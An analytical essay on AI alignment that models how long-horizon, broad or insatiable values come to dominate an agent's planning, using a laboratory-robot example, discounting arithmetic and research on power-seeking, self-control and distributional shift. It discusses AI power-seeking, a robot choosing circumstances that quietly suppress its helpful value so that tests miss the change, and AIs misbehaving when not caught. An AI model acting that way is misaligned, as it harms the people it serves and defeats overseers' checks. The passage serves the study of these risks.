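Byrnes returned to the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he considers building an AI with counterparts of two human drives, sympathy and the drive for approval. Sympathy makes it rewarding to think that someone else is happy, and mainly produces a value about outcomes, that people feel pleasure. The drive for approval makes it rewarding to be thought well of, and can develop into pride in one's own honesty or helpfulness, which is largely a value about conduct. Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether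 the first value would override the second.

The pessimist fears that an AI which wanted universal bliss and also respected social norms would reach bliss by changing the norms. Each step would be small enough to be acceptable at the time, but after enough of them nobody would object to a future that people today would find horrible. The optimist answers that this assumes the value about conduct is short-sighted. An AI that took pride in its conduct and planned well would notice where the steps were leading and count that against taking them. This is the best reply to the premise about unequal use, because it lets the value about conduct use better planning too.

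The pessimist objects that a value about conduct which looks that far ahead has become a value about outcomes. Byrnes's optimist replies that a person can take pride in the story of a whole life, which can include both acting honestly now and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist is not persuaded, because the two will sometimes conflict and nobody has shown which would prevail.

Better planning could also weaken a value about conduct even if no other value competes with it. Byrnes describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty, and says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself caught and ashamed. A far more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would detect, so fear of discovery would no longer restrain it. But Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught even when the listener would not much mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people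 by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his honesty rests mainly on pride in being honest. He thinks motives like that can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

The optimist's most general argument is that sympathy can vary in strength. With unlimited sympathy, the AI would pursue bliss ruthlessly, and with sympathy close to zero, the sympathy would have no effect. At some strengths in between, sympathy should do something useful without overriding the AI's other values. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem insoluble in principle, but that the failure could well happen in practice and designers would have to get the balance right.

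This argument compares settings as if they stayed where the designer put them, but according to the takeover argument they would change. Suppose sympathy starts with 30 per cent of the influence over an AI's plans and gains one percentage point with every round of planning. Starting it at 10 per cent would only delay the takeover by twenty rounds. If pride in good conduct instead counteracted sympathy more strongly as sympathy's influence grew, many starting points would lead to a stable mixture.

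The optimist points out that humans have both drives and do not force their neighbours into bliss machines. This is evidence that a mixture can last a lifetime in an agent that plans about as well as a person and has other people around to object. The pessimist doubts that the mixture will last for humanity as a whole in the long run. The optimist replies that human culture drifts because nobody steers it, whereas a single powerful AI could foresee the drift.

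## Why values about the distant future gain most from better planning

Byrnes's optimist and pessimist disagree about whether an agent's pride in good conduct can lead it to plan far enough ahead to preserve that pride. A value's time horizon matters because much of what a better planner adds is foresight, and foresight changes a value's bids only if the value concerns outcomes that the planner couldn't foresee before.

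A reflex gains nothing from better planning. The heat of a stove makes someone pull their hand back, whether or not they can predict the next ten years. The wish to help an injured technician gains a little, since a better planner may find a quicker way to the first-aid kit, but better planning adds nothing once the technician has a bandage. The wish for a comfortable old age gains much more. Someone who plans one year ahead counts only one year's interest on £1,000 of savings, and each extra year of foresight strengthens the case for saving.

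### Bids and search depth

In a simple model, Help bids a fixed 5 whenever someone in the room needs help. The robot could instead set up an automatic rig, which would produce one result per step from then on. A planner that looks d steps ahead foresees d results, so Results bids d for the rig. Help wins 5 to 3 when the planner looks 3 steps ahead, but Results wins 10 to 5 when it looks 10 steps ahead. The technician's cut is just as bad in both cases and the values are the same, so the outcome changes only because the planner has improved.

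Raising Help's fixed bid would only postpone the change. If Help bid 50, it would lose once the planner looked 51 steps ahead.

However, the model assumes that the robot must set up the rig now or never. If it could set up the rig one step later, after fetching the kit, it would lose only one result by helping first. Results would then bid only 1 against the delay, and Help would win at any search depth. Deeper search therefore favours a long-run value mainly when a choice closes off an opportunity, for example when a sample will spoil within the hour.

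### Discounting

So far, distant results have counted as much as near ones in the bid from Results. If each step of delay instead multiplies a result's weight by a discount factor of 0.8, the bid becomes 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᵈ, which equals 4 × (1 − 0.8ᵈ). This stays below 4 however large d gets, so Help always wins.

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Bid of Results with no discounting | With a factor of 0.9 | With a factor of 0.8 |
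|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 8.6 | just under 4 |

With a discount factor γ, the bid can't exceed γ/(1 − γ), which is above 5 only if γ is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. Capture in this model therefore requires weak discounting as well as deep search. One lost decision would not amount to capture, but if such an investment were available whenever somebody needed help, Help would lose every time.

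Better planning need not weaken a value's discounting of the future. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and at choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures on every day except future Tuesdays. This man could plan superbly and still choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Monday. Similarly, a value that ignores everything after next week could keep that limit in an agent that plans very well.

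Some apparent discounting, though, is only doubt about whether the later reward will arrive. Suppose that Results itself has a discount factor of 0.9, and that the rig has an eight in nine chance of surviving each step. Together these give a factor of 0.8, and Help always wins. A better planner might learn how to stop the rig from breaking down. The factor would then rise to 0.9, and Results would beat Help whenever the planner looked at least eight steps ahead.

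### Scope

A value with broader scope has a separate advantage, because it takes part in more of the agent's plans. Suppose the robot makes ten plans a day, and somebody needs help during one of them. Results bids on all ten, while Help bids only on that one. Even if Help wins it easily, the other nine plans may already have committed the robot's time, as its Sunday plan for the month did.

A value can have a wide scope without a long horizon, or the reverse. A dislike of effort influences nearly every plan a person makes, but it concerns the next hour and gains little from foresight. A gardener's hope that a young oak will shade his grandchildren reaches decades ahead, but it seldom affects his plans outside the garden. Results has both a wide scope and a long horizon, so it influences many plans and gains more from foresight.

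An agent that can edit its own goals might also delete a value with narrow scope. Bostrom points out that storing and processing part of a goal uses resources. If that part is unlikely enough to matter, the agent has a reason to delete it. A robot that met an injured person once in twenty years might drop Help to save memory.

### Means that serve almost any long-run aim

An agent that plans far ahead also finds that certain means are useful for many different ends, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" usually has a reason to stay in existence and to keep that goal, so that it can go on working towards it. It also has a reason to gather resources, since matter, energy and computing time can serve nearly any purpose. Electricity and bench space would help the robot whether Results concerned soil samples or new drugs, while Help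 needs only a first-aid kit and a few minutes.

Help had some protection when the rig could wait, but it loses part of that protection when the robot can gather resources. Suppose the robot can build a new rig at every step, and each rig produces one result per step. If the robot stops for one step to fetch the kit, it will have one fewer rig at every later step and so lose d results over d steps. The bid from Results against even a one-step interruption is now d, although no opportunity closes.

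The robot still chooses to help if the discount factor is 0.8, because the lost results then count for less than 4. It also chooses to help if the laboratory has room for only four rigs, because it would then fill the room one step late and lose four results in all, however far ahead it looked.

Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate can discourage an agent from investing. But he also argues that steady discounting wouldn't stop a superintelligent agent from spreading through space. From today's point of view, a probe that the agent launches in a hundred million years is worth almost nothing, but so are the resources needed to launch it. Discounting protects the agent's other values against investments whose benefits arrive slowly, but does much less against a long series of investments that each bring benefits soon.

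Alex Turner worked on a mathematical version of instrumental convergence before he helped to start shard theory. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In one of its examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can settle, and the left-hand room has one. Suppose that every place has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets an average of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two places gets an average of 2/3. More ways of assigning the rewards favour going right than going left, because the right-hand room has more places to choose from.

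The preference for keeping options open depends on how much the agent values future rewards. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only its next reward, so if rewards are random, left and right are equally likely to be best. The theorems that apply to a broad range of environments assume a discount factor of exactly 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a factor close to 1 will gather resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that short-sighted agents may also seek power, but a kind that benefits them immediately.

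Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting possible rewards reveals little about what a particular agent will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The network offers so many options that the same mathematics implies most agents would go in and stay there. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, the number of options isn't what matters. This objection is less damaging to the robot example, which specifies what Results favours and doesn't need to count possible rewards.

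Thorstad's other objection applies directly to an agent with several values. An agent may not pursue a means even when it would be useful for its goals. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Help might similarly bid against a plan to spend the first-aid budget on rigs. But Thorstad's scruples apply whenever he considers a robbery, whereas Help makes no bids when nobody else is in the room. His objection is therefore strong for agents whose other values have a wide scope, and weak for agents whose other values are narrow.

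Usefulness alone also leaves many choices open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The paper still suggests that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Results gains less from instrumental convergence in a laboratory with a fixed budget and a locked door.

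### When the nearer reward wins

People often abandon long-run plans for something close at hand. In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2005) traces this to how they discount delayed rewards. In conventional theories, a person discounts delay at a constant rate. As time passes, every option's value then changes in the same proportion, so someone who prefers work to drink in the morning still prefers work in the afternoon. Ainslie argues that people and other animals discount hyperbolically, so that the value of a reward is roughly its size divided by the delay. A common formula is A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the value falls with delay.

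A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* describes a drinker who makes plans in the morning and breaks them in the afternoon. Suppose an afternoon drink is worth 6 to him, a productive evening is worth 10, the day has three parts, and k is 1. In the morning, the drink is one part of the day away and worth 6/2 = 3, while the productive evening is two parts away and worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so he plans to work. By the afternoon, the drink is worth 6 and the productive evening only 10/2 = 5, so he drinks.

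The same curve also helps values about the distant future, because it flattens out at long delays. Suppose Results discounts hyperbolically, with k set so that a result one step away has a weight of 0.8, as before. The weights then fall more slowly than they would at a constant rate, and their sum grows without limit. Results overtakes Help's bid of 5 once the planner looks 12 steps ahead. So under hyperbolic discounting a single nearby reward outweighs a single later one, but a long enough stream of later rewards can outweigh both.

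To measure how an artificial system discounts future rewards, researchers must separate how much the future matters to it from how far ahead it can plan. The standard method, described in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), is to make the system choose between two options that differ only in reward and delay. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to sixty months. The choices of GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the constant-rate fit got worse. The researchers took this to mean that these models give the future considerable weight.

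*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also used choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, and found much less order. Willingness to wait should rise with the extra money and fall with the delay, but most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, showed no such pattern. Hypothetical choices about money are in any case weak evidence of how far ahead a model would plan its own actions.

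Even if better planning lets the drinker foresee his evening in perfect detail, in the afternoon the work is still worth 5 to him and the drink 6. But foresight can change what he thinks he is choosing between. Ainslie describes the problem as a bargain between a person's interests at different times. If the drinker expects to repeat today's choice on each of the next three days, he compares four drinks, with a total discounted value of about 8.96, to four productive evenings, with a total of about 9.16, so he works.

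This depends on his believing that today's choice predicts the others. A better planner may give him a more accurate idea of his own habits, but it can also find reasons to treat today as an exception, such as a friend's visit or a bad night's sleep. If he accepts one of these reasons, he goes back to comparing 6 with 5.

Planning helps the long-run value most in the morning, when the drink is still some time away. The drinker can then arrange to have no drink within reach that afternoon, so it won't matter how much he wants one.

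## Choosing situations in which rival values stay silent

A drinker with no drink within reach may want one as much as he did the week before, but nothing around him triggers the desire or lets him act on it. Psychologists use the term "situation selection" for choosing which circumstances to enter, and so which values will become active there. A value that benefits from such a choice can determine what the agent does without being stronger than the others.

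### The night shift

Suppose the laboratory robot can work either a day shift or a night shift, each 100 steps long. Somebody who needs help is in the room during 20 steps of the day shift and one step of the night shift. The robot always stops work to help and produces one result in each remaining step, so the day shift yields 80 results and the night shift 99.

The robot sets its schedule while the room is empty, so its Help value bids nothing on either shift. Its Results value bids 80 for the day shift and 99 for the night shift, and the robot chooses nights. Help now settles one decision in a hundred instead of one in five, although it still bids 8 for the first-aid kit whenever a technician cuts her hand.

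The night shift makes the cue for Help appear less often but doesn't weaken Help itself, so putting an injured person in the room would not expose the change. The robot would still fetch the kit. By the strict definition, then, Results has not captured the robot, yet people in the laboratory get a twentieth of the help they used to. To detect the change, an observer would have to compare the situations the robot chooses with those it would otherwise meet.

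The arrangement also tends to last. If the robot reviews its schedule at a random step of each shift, the chance that somebody needs help at that moment is one in five on the day shift and one in a hundred on the night shift.

### What happens to a value that nothing triggers

How the night shift affects Help depends on how the robot learns. Reinforcement strengthens whatever influenced a rewarded action, so it does nothing for a value that influenced none. If the robot's values changed only through reinforcement, Help's bid would stay at 8 through any number of quiet nights. Isolation might even protect Help. In animal conditioning, a response weakens when its cue keeps appearing without the reward, so an animal that never meets the cue doesn't lose the response this way.

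However, many training methods for neural networks also shrink every weight slightly at each update, a technique called weight decay. Suppose each step cuts Help's bid by 0.1 per cent, and each time the robot helps somebody, the bid rises by 0.04. The additions and the shrinkage then balance at a bid of 8 on the day shift and 0.4 on the night shift.

With the bids in the original table, the robot fetches the kit only if Help bids more than 6. On nights, the bid drops below 6 after about 300 steps, when the robot has met about three people who needed help. The robot helps nobody after that, so the bid gets no additions and shrinks towards zero. The test with an injured person would now show that Results has displaced Help.

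In a neural network, different values may also share weights. Training on experiments could then alter Help, for better or worse, without any decay.

### Predicting which cues trigger which values

The robot needed to predict only its interruptions, but a more capable agent could also predict its own values. Turner gives a reason to expect this in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, his imagined account of training an AI to make diamonds. Suppose he wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he imagines walking past a bag on his way out but doesn't foresee that it will make him want pretzels, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. An AI that learns by predicting its observations would make similar mistakes until it learned which situations activate which of its values.

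Someone who knows that passing a bag of pretzels makes him want them can leave by the back door to avoid the craving. He can also walk past the bag on purpose to work up an appetite.

Turner lists the values of his imagined AI and the situations that activate each one. Its drives to acquire diamonds and to gain power are active nearly everywhere. Its wish to play games is active when a video game is nearby, and its weak wish for approval is active near people, in settings like those of its early training. A plan that takes the AI away from people would leave the wish for approval inactive. Turner also notes that a change of context alone could shift control from one value to another, if the diamond value governed the AI in training but deployment activated the drive for power more strongly.

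When Turner's imagined AI finally merges its values into one policy, only the values "activated at the time of the handshake" take part. A value could therefore exclude a rival by timing the merger, though Turner does not describe this.

### How people use their surroundings

James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford, sorted ways of regulating emotion by how early each one acts. A person can choose a situation, change it, direct attention within it, think about it differently or, once the emotion has arisen, suppress the response. In *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016) applied this scheme to impulses. They argue that self-control is easier when people choose or change their situation in advance, as when a partygoer sits far from the drinks or a student goes to the library without a phone.

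*MindHike, a Digital Coaching Application to Promote Self-Control* defines situation selection as deliberately choosing situations that favour a person's goals over temptations. The robot does the same when it chooses the night shift, except that the value guiding its choice need not be the right one.

*Beyond Willpower*, by Duckworth, Laibson and Milkman, reviews two experiments that compared changing a situation with resisting temptation in it. Researchers told some high school and college students to remove temptations from sight, told others to use willpower, and gave the rest no strategy. In both experiments, the students who removed temptations did better, by their own reports, at meeting their study goals over the following week. Among the college students, weaker feelings of temptation accounted for part of the difference.

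Exam scores are a more objective measure. In *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022) asked 5,563 American students how they had made themselves practise for a college entrance exam, on which the average score was 1,248. Among students with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, those who used at least one self-control strategy scored about 19 points higher, while those who "just forced" themselves scored about 7 points higher. A second study, of 14,259 students, found the same pattern. But the students chose their own methods, so the keenest may have used more strategies. Some strategies were also mental, such as remembering why they were studying, so this is weak evidence about choosing situations in particular.

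A randomised trial found no clear advantage for situational strategies. Seffen, König and Dohle (2026), in *Self-control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, recruited 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat. For three weeks, one group received daily tips about situations, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. A second group received tips about attention, thoughts and willpower, and a third received the two kinds on alternating days. A control group received only reminders to fill in a diary.

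Across all four groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from 59 to 72 per cent. The groups that received tips increased their meat-free meals more than the control group, and the group that received both kinds of tips increased them most. But the researchers found no credible difference between situational tips and the other kind, and no group reduced the total amount of meat it ate credibly more than the control group. They aimed for 252 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference. They also tested advice, which students could ignore or be unable to follow.

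The argument about takeover requires only that a choice of surroundings can affect which desire a person acts on. The two experiments on studying support this. The argument doesn't require situation selection to work better than willpower, and the trial raises doubts mainly about how far advice helps people use situation selection.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device lets people restrict or penalize some of the options they will have later. Duckworth and colleagues describe a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account that locked their money until a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. After a year, the savings rates of customers who received the offer were 81 per cent higher than those of similar customers who didn't. In another trial, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a urine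 test six months later. Of the smokers offered this, 13.5 per cent passed the test, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

These devices affect desires in different ways. A customer with a locked account may want to spend as much as ever but cannot, and a smoker who has made a deposit can still smoke but at a higher price. Deleting a video game from a tablet is closer to the night shift example, because it removes the cue.

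*Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) used brain imaging to compare willpower with precommitment, which means voluntarily restricting one's access to a temptation. According to the University of Cambridge's *Want to stick with your diet*, the volunteers were healthy men who chose between seeing mildly enjoyable erotic pictures immediately and extremely enjoyable ones after a delay. They chose the delayed pictures more readily when they could precommit, and the most impulsive men benefited most.

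An agent with one constant discount rate has no reason to restrict its own later choices. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, argue that the best explanation of precommitment is a decision system that uses several discount rates. Suppose an agent discounts each reward twice, by a factor of 0.9 per step and by a factor of 0.5 per step, and averages the two results. A reward of 7 one step away is worth 4.9 to it, so it prefers a reward of 5 now. One step earlier, the same two rewards are worth about 3.7 and 3.5, so it prefers the larger one and has a reason to make the smaller one unavailable.

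People usually use commitment devices to protect a considered value, but the same method can protect a destructive one. A man who drinks too much may stop visiting his sister because he feels ashamed around her. Duckworth and colleagues describe self-control as choosing what a person values more lastingly, which the person recognises best from a distance. That standard works for biscuits and cigarettes, but the robot's night shift would meet it too, because Help is inactive from a distance. A fairer standard would also consider what the agent prefers while the silenced value is active.

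### Learners that change their own inputs

An agent can benefit from changing its circumstances even if it didn't plan the change. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning systems whose behaviour changes the inputs they receive. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Similarly, the robot gets more results by moving to a shift with few interruptions than by getting better at its work.

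Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner that is supposed to consider only the present would still act to influence its later situations. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its reward by 1/2 at that step and lowered it by 1 at the next. The discount factor was 0, so the agent was supposed to defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did.

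The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Agents trained this way often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier cooperation, so they did better than their rivals and the procedure copied them.

Even without copying, a standard method called Q-learning, also with a discount factor of 0, led the agent to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

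Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender. Each article it put at the top increased the reader's interest in the article's topic, and types of user who disliked the top articles came back less often. After a few hundred steps, the users usually all belonged to one type. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, but population-based training made it faster. Their recommender was a very small network, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in real services.

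Their findings weaken the protection that heavy discounting gave Help. Suppose a laboratory ran ten robots, some on days and some on nights, and regularly replaced the settings of the least productive with those of the most productive. It would end up with robots that work at night, even if none of them planned beyond its next step.

The researchers proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment so that the benefit of what one learner does goes to the next to arrive. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in their simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated recommender. In the laboratory, rotating the robots through one another's schedules would stop a robot that chose nights from outscoring the others, but not a robot from planning ahead, because Results favours experiments whichever robot runs them.

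### When the move fails

The robot chose nights because it left the injured people out of its planning. Suppose it had pictured them, and that this had triggered Help at an eighth of its usual strength. The night shift means helping 19 fewer people, so Help would have bid 19 against it, cancelling the 19 extra results. Any stronger response would have kept the robot on days.

Remembering the people may not be enough. The robot's value of helping people has too short a horizon to include a technician who might cut her hand next Tuesday, even if the robot pictures her vividly. A value can bid against a plan that would suppress it only if its horizon is at least as long as the plan's.

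People often misjudge their inactive desires. Duckworth and colleagues note that most people wrongly expect to overcome their own self-control problems soon, while expecting other people's to persist. Someone who makes this mistake sees no need to hide the biscuits, leaves them on the counter and eats them that evening. Leaving an inactive desire out of a plan can therefore make it more likely to be satisfied, as well as less.

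Choosing situations also fails when the agent can't avoid the cue. Earlier studies that Seffen and colleagues cite found that people struggle most to avoid meat when they eat out, eat with others or attend barbecues, and few would give up their friends to eat less meat.

Sometimes another person chooses the situation. If the laboratory's manager assigns the shifts, Results does not affect the schedule, and the robot works days because she tells it to.

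An agent can't avoid some cues by choosing a different situation. The robot's battery runs down on both the day and night shifts, so Charge becomes active on both and the robot has to stop and recharge.

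## Values that can be satisfied against values that cannot

The robot has to recharge on either shift, but not for long. Charge is a satiable value, which means that demand for it falls to zero once it reaches a set level, here a battery at 80 per cent. Hunger works in much the same way. Results is an insatiable value, because no number of experiments is enough.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

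Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a certain level, the set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning. Their model describes an animal's internal state H as a list of variables h₁, h₂, …, each with a set point h₁*, h₂*, …. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

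D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An outcome that changes the internal state by K, such as a meal, earns a reward equal to the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The numbers m and n set the shape of the drive. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that when both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin assume that n > m > 1, so each step away from the set point increases the drive by more than the last.

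Suppose that n is 4, m is 2 and the battery is the robot's only need. The drive is then the square of the battery's distance from its set point, measured here in steps of 10 percentage points. A battery at 10 per cent is seven steps below the set point of 80 per cent, so the drive is 49. Charging by one step lowers the drive to 36 and earns a reward of 13. The same step earns 3 when the battery is at 60 per cent and 1 when it is at 70. At 80 per cent it earns −1, because it overshoots the set point.

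### Urgent needs

An urgent need also makes other rewards smaller. If the robot's motor is three steps too hot, charging from 60 to 70 per cent earns only about 0.8 instead of 3. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. A satiable value therefore has the most influence when the agent's need for it is greatest. But the formula covers only needs that have set points, so it does not predict how much hunger would reduce a desire for fame.

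Animals can also learn to act before a need arises, which protects them when urgency would come too late. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received an ethanol injection every day after a distinctive cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model, an agent learns such a response because it prevents a larger deviation later. Better prediction can therefore help an agent satisfy a satiable value too, but only until the set point is secure.

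Weak discounting makes a satiable value easier to put off. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising reward is the same as minimising deviation from the set points, but only if the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, so a month at 10 per cent charge followed by a recharge gives the same total as a month at 80 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a full recharge from 10 per cent by one step reduces the robot's discounted reward by only 0.49, so any larger bid from Results can delay it. With a factor of 0.8, the reduction is 9.8.

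### Dividing resources in the long run

Suppose an agent divides R units of some resource, such as money or computing time, between two values. Giving x units to the satiable value is worth ln(x), the natural logarithm of x, and giving y units to the insatiable value is worth y. The agent adds these two worths, as the robot adds its bids.

When the satiable value already has x units, adding a little more is worth 1/x per unit, while adding to the insatiable value is always worth 1 per unit. The agent therefore gives units to the satiable value until x reaches 1, and gives the rest to the insatiable one. An agent with less than one unit gives all of it to the satiable value, an agent with 2 units gives half, and an agent with 100 units gives a hundredth.

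Strictly, this value has diminishing returns but no set point, because ln(x) never stops rising. Demand for it stops at 1 because the rival's returns do not diminish. Its share behaves differently against other rivals.

| Units to divide | Share of ln(x) against a rival worth y | Against a rival worth 2√y | Against a rival worth ln(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 50% |
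| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A value with diminishing returns keeps its share if its rival's returns diminish just as fast. Against a rival whose returns don't diminish, even a much stronger satiable value loses share as R grows. If the satiable value were ten times as strong, worth 10 ln(x), the agent would give it the first 10 units and everything beyond that to the rival.

An agent that plans better can usually obtain more to spend, which raises R. As R grows, nearly all of the agent's further effort serves the insatiable value. The satiable value is not yet suppressed, because it still gets its unit first at every level of wealth. An agent that lost 99 of its 100 units would spend the last one on it. By the strict definition, the insatiable value has not captured the agent, since the satiable value still determines the decisions it used to determine.

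### When one value damages what another needs

The need stays met in this example only because spending on the insatiable value does not reduce the supply that the satiable value draws on. Suppose instead that each unit the agent spends on the insatiable value permanently ruins 1 per cent of the original supply. With 100 units, the agent now does best to spend 98 on the insatiable value and 2 on the satiable one. Those 2 units obtain only 0.04 units of what the agent needs, because 98 per cent of the supply is gone.

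The agent makes this choice knowing the damage it will do. It could have kept the satiable value fully satisfied by spending 10 units on it and 90 on the insatiable one, but it would have given up 8 in value to keep about 3.2. Taking the agent's wealth away afterwards no longer restores the satiable value, because the last unit spent on it would add only 0.02.

The logarithm makes the satiable value unusually hard to override. As x approaches zero, ln(x) falls without limit, so the agent never lets the need go entirely unmet. A homeostatic drive may be easier to override. The robot's battery cannot fall below zero, so its drive cannot exceed 64, and Results could in principle outweigh it even when the battery was empty.

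In practice, a robot dominated by Results is unlikely to let its battery run flat, because it needs power for its experiments. A value that can be satisfied is much safer when the value competing with it depends on the same resource. An ambitious lawyer has to eat to work, but she can work without seeing her brother, so her wish for an occasional evening with him lacks this protection.

A damaged body can also become worse at repairing itself. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the term "vulnerability" for cases where an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. The lawyer may sleep less to win a promotion, become less organised, and then need longer hours to do the same work, which leaves her less able to sleep as her need for it grows.

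### How much of what people want can be satisfied

The research proposal *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* claims that most biological and emotional aims have a target range, while most aims that are means to other ends have diminishing returns. People's attitudes to money fit the second claim. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that people are typically risk-averse in resources. For example, someone who prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing values the first $40 more than half as much as $100. This shows that each extra dollar matters less, but not that people ever have enough money.

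Money can help meet many different needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, people come to want it because they learn that it leads to things that reduce their drives. A full stomach ends the demand for food, but a rich man can still want money for needs he doesn't yet have. Status, by contrast, depends on rank, so the level that satisfied someone last year may not satisfy him after his neighbour is promoted.

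Even an ordinary appetite can overshoot its set point. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for eating. Their simulated agent started 50 units below its set point. It settled at that point with normal food and above it with tasty food of the same nutritional content. The bonus raised the level at which the agent stopped eating but did not make its appetite unlimited.

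*Can the AI be satisfied*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that it makes little difference whether most wants are satiable. People fight for oxygen when they lack it and forget about it when they have enough, but their wishes for wealth, for the admiration of their peers and for a better world are harder to satisfy. One insatiable want is enough to make the whole set of preferences insatiable, as in the sum of ln(x) and y.

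People keep sleeping and eating as they get richer, partly because they can't buy a longer day. Someone who needs eight hours of sleep spends a third of the day on it at any income. An AI that could run more copies of itself would not have this limit, so it could end up spending only a tiny share of its effort on the values that can be satisfied.

The essay uses chimpanzees as its example of the damage. Many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm, but people also want land and wood. They can take the chimpanzees' territory without giving up their own, so they destroy the animals' habitat as a side effect.

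### Satiable goals as a safety measure

If an insatiable value makes an agent take ever more, designers might try to build agents without one. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* argues that homeostatic goals make AI safer because they are bounded. An agent with such goals would avoid having too much even of the thing it pursues, and would keep switching between its needs. In reply to a comment, the author adds that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent.

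Forethought's looser proposal is to train AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and thought it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world, would refuse any payment smaller than half the universe. Forethought suggests aiming for the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1, and $394 is already worth 0.98. The AI would rather have a 51 per cent chance of $394 than a 50 per cent chance of everything, so its developers could pay it to cooperate.

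The deal fails if the AI is almost certain that it would win, because no payment can then be more likely than victory. An AI whose wants were too easily met might also choose a near-certain theft of $10 over the chance of $394. And developers can train an AI only on small gambles, so they would have to hope that its caution extends to very large ones. But the proposal addresses the right part of the earlier sum, because it gives diminishing returns to whatever value the AI spends its resources on.

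Developers could instead satisfy the wants that an AI already has. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. For example, if an AI cared about getting high scores on its tasks, its developers could guarantee it a high score as long as they did not catch it undermining them. With that want satisfied, it could attend to other things, including a genuine wish to help.

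Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied values may let its other values take over. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from Redwood Research, imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious and dangerous. Satisfying the 90 per cent would leave the ambitious motives in control of its behaviour, although the AI would still fear losing what it had been given if its developers caught it misbehaving. The paper also warns that the AI might become lazy, because training may have tuned its motives to work well together.

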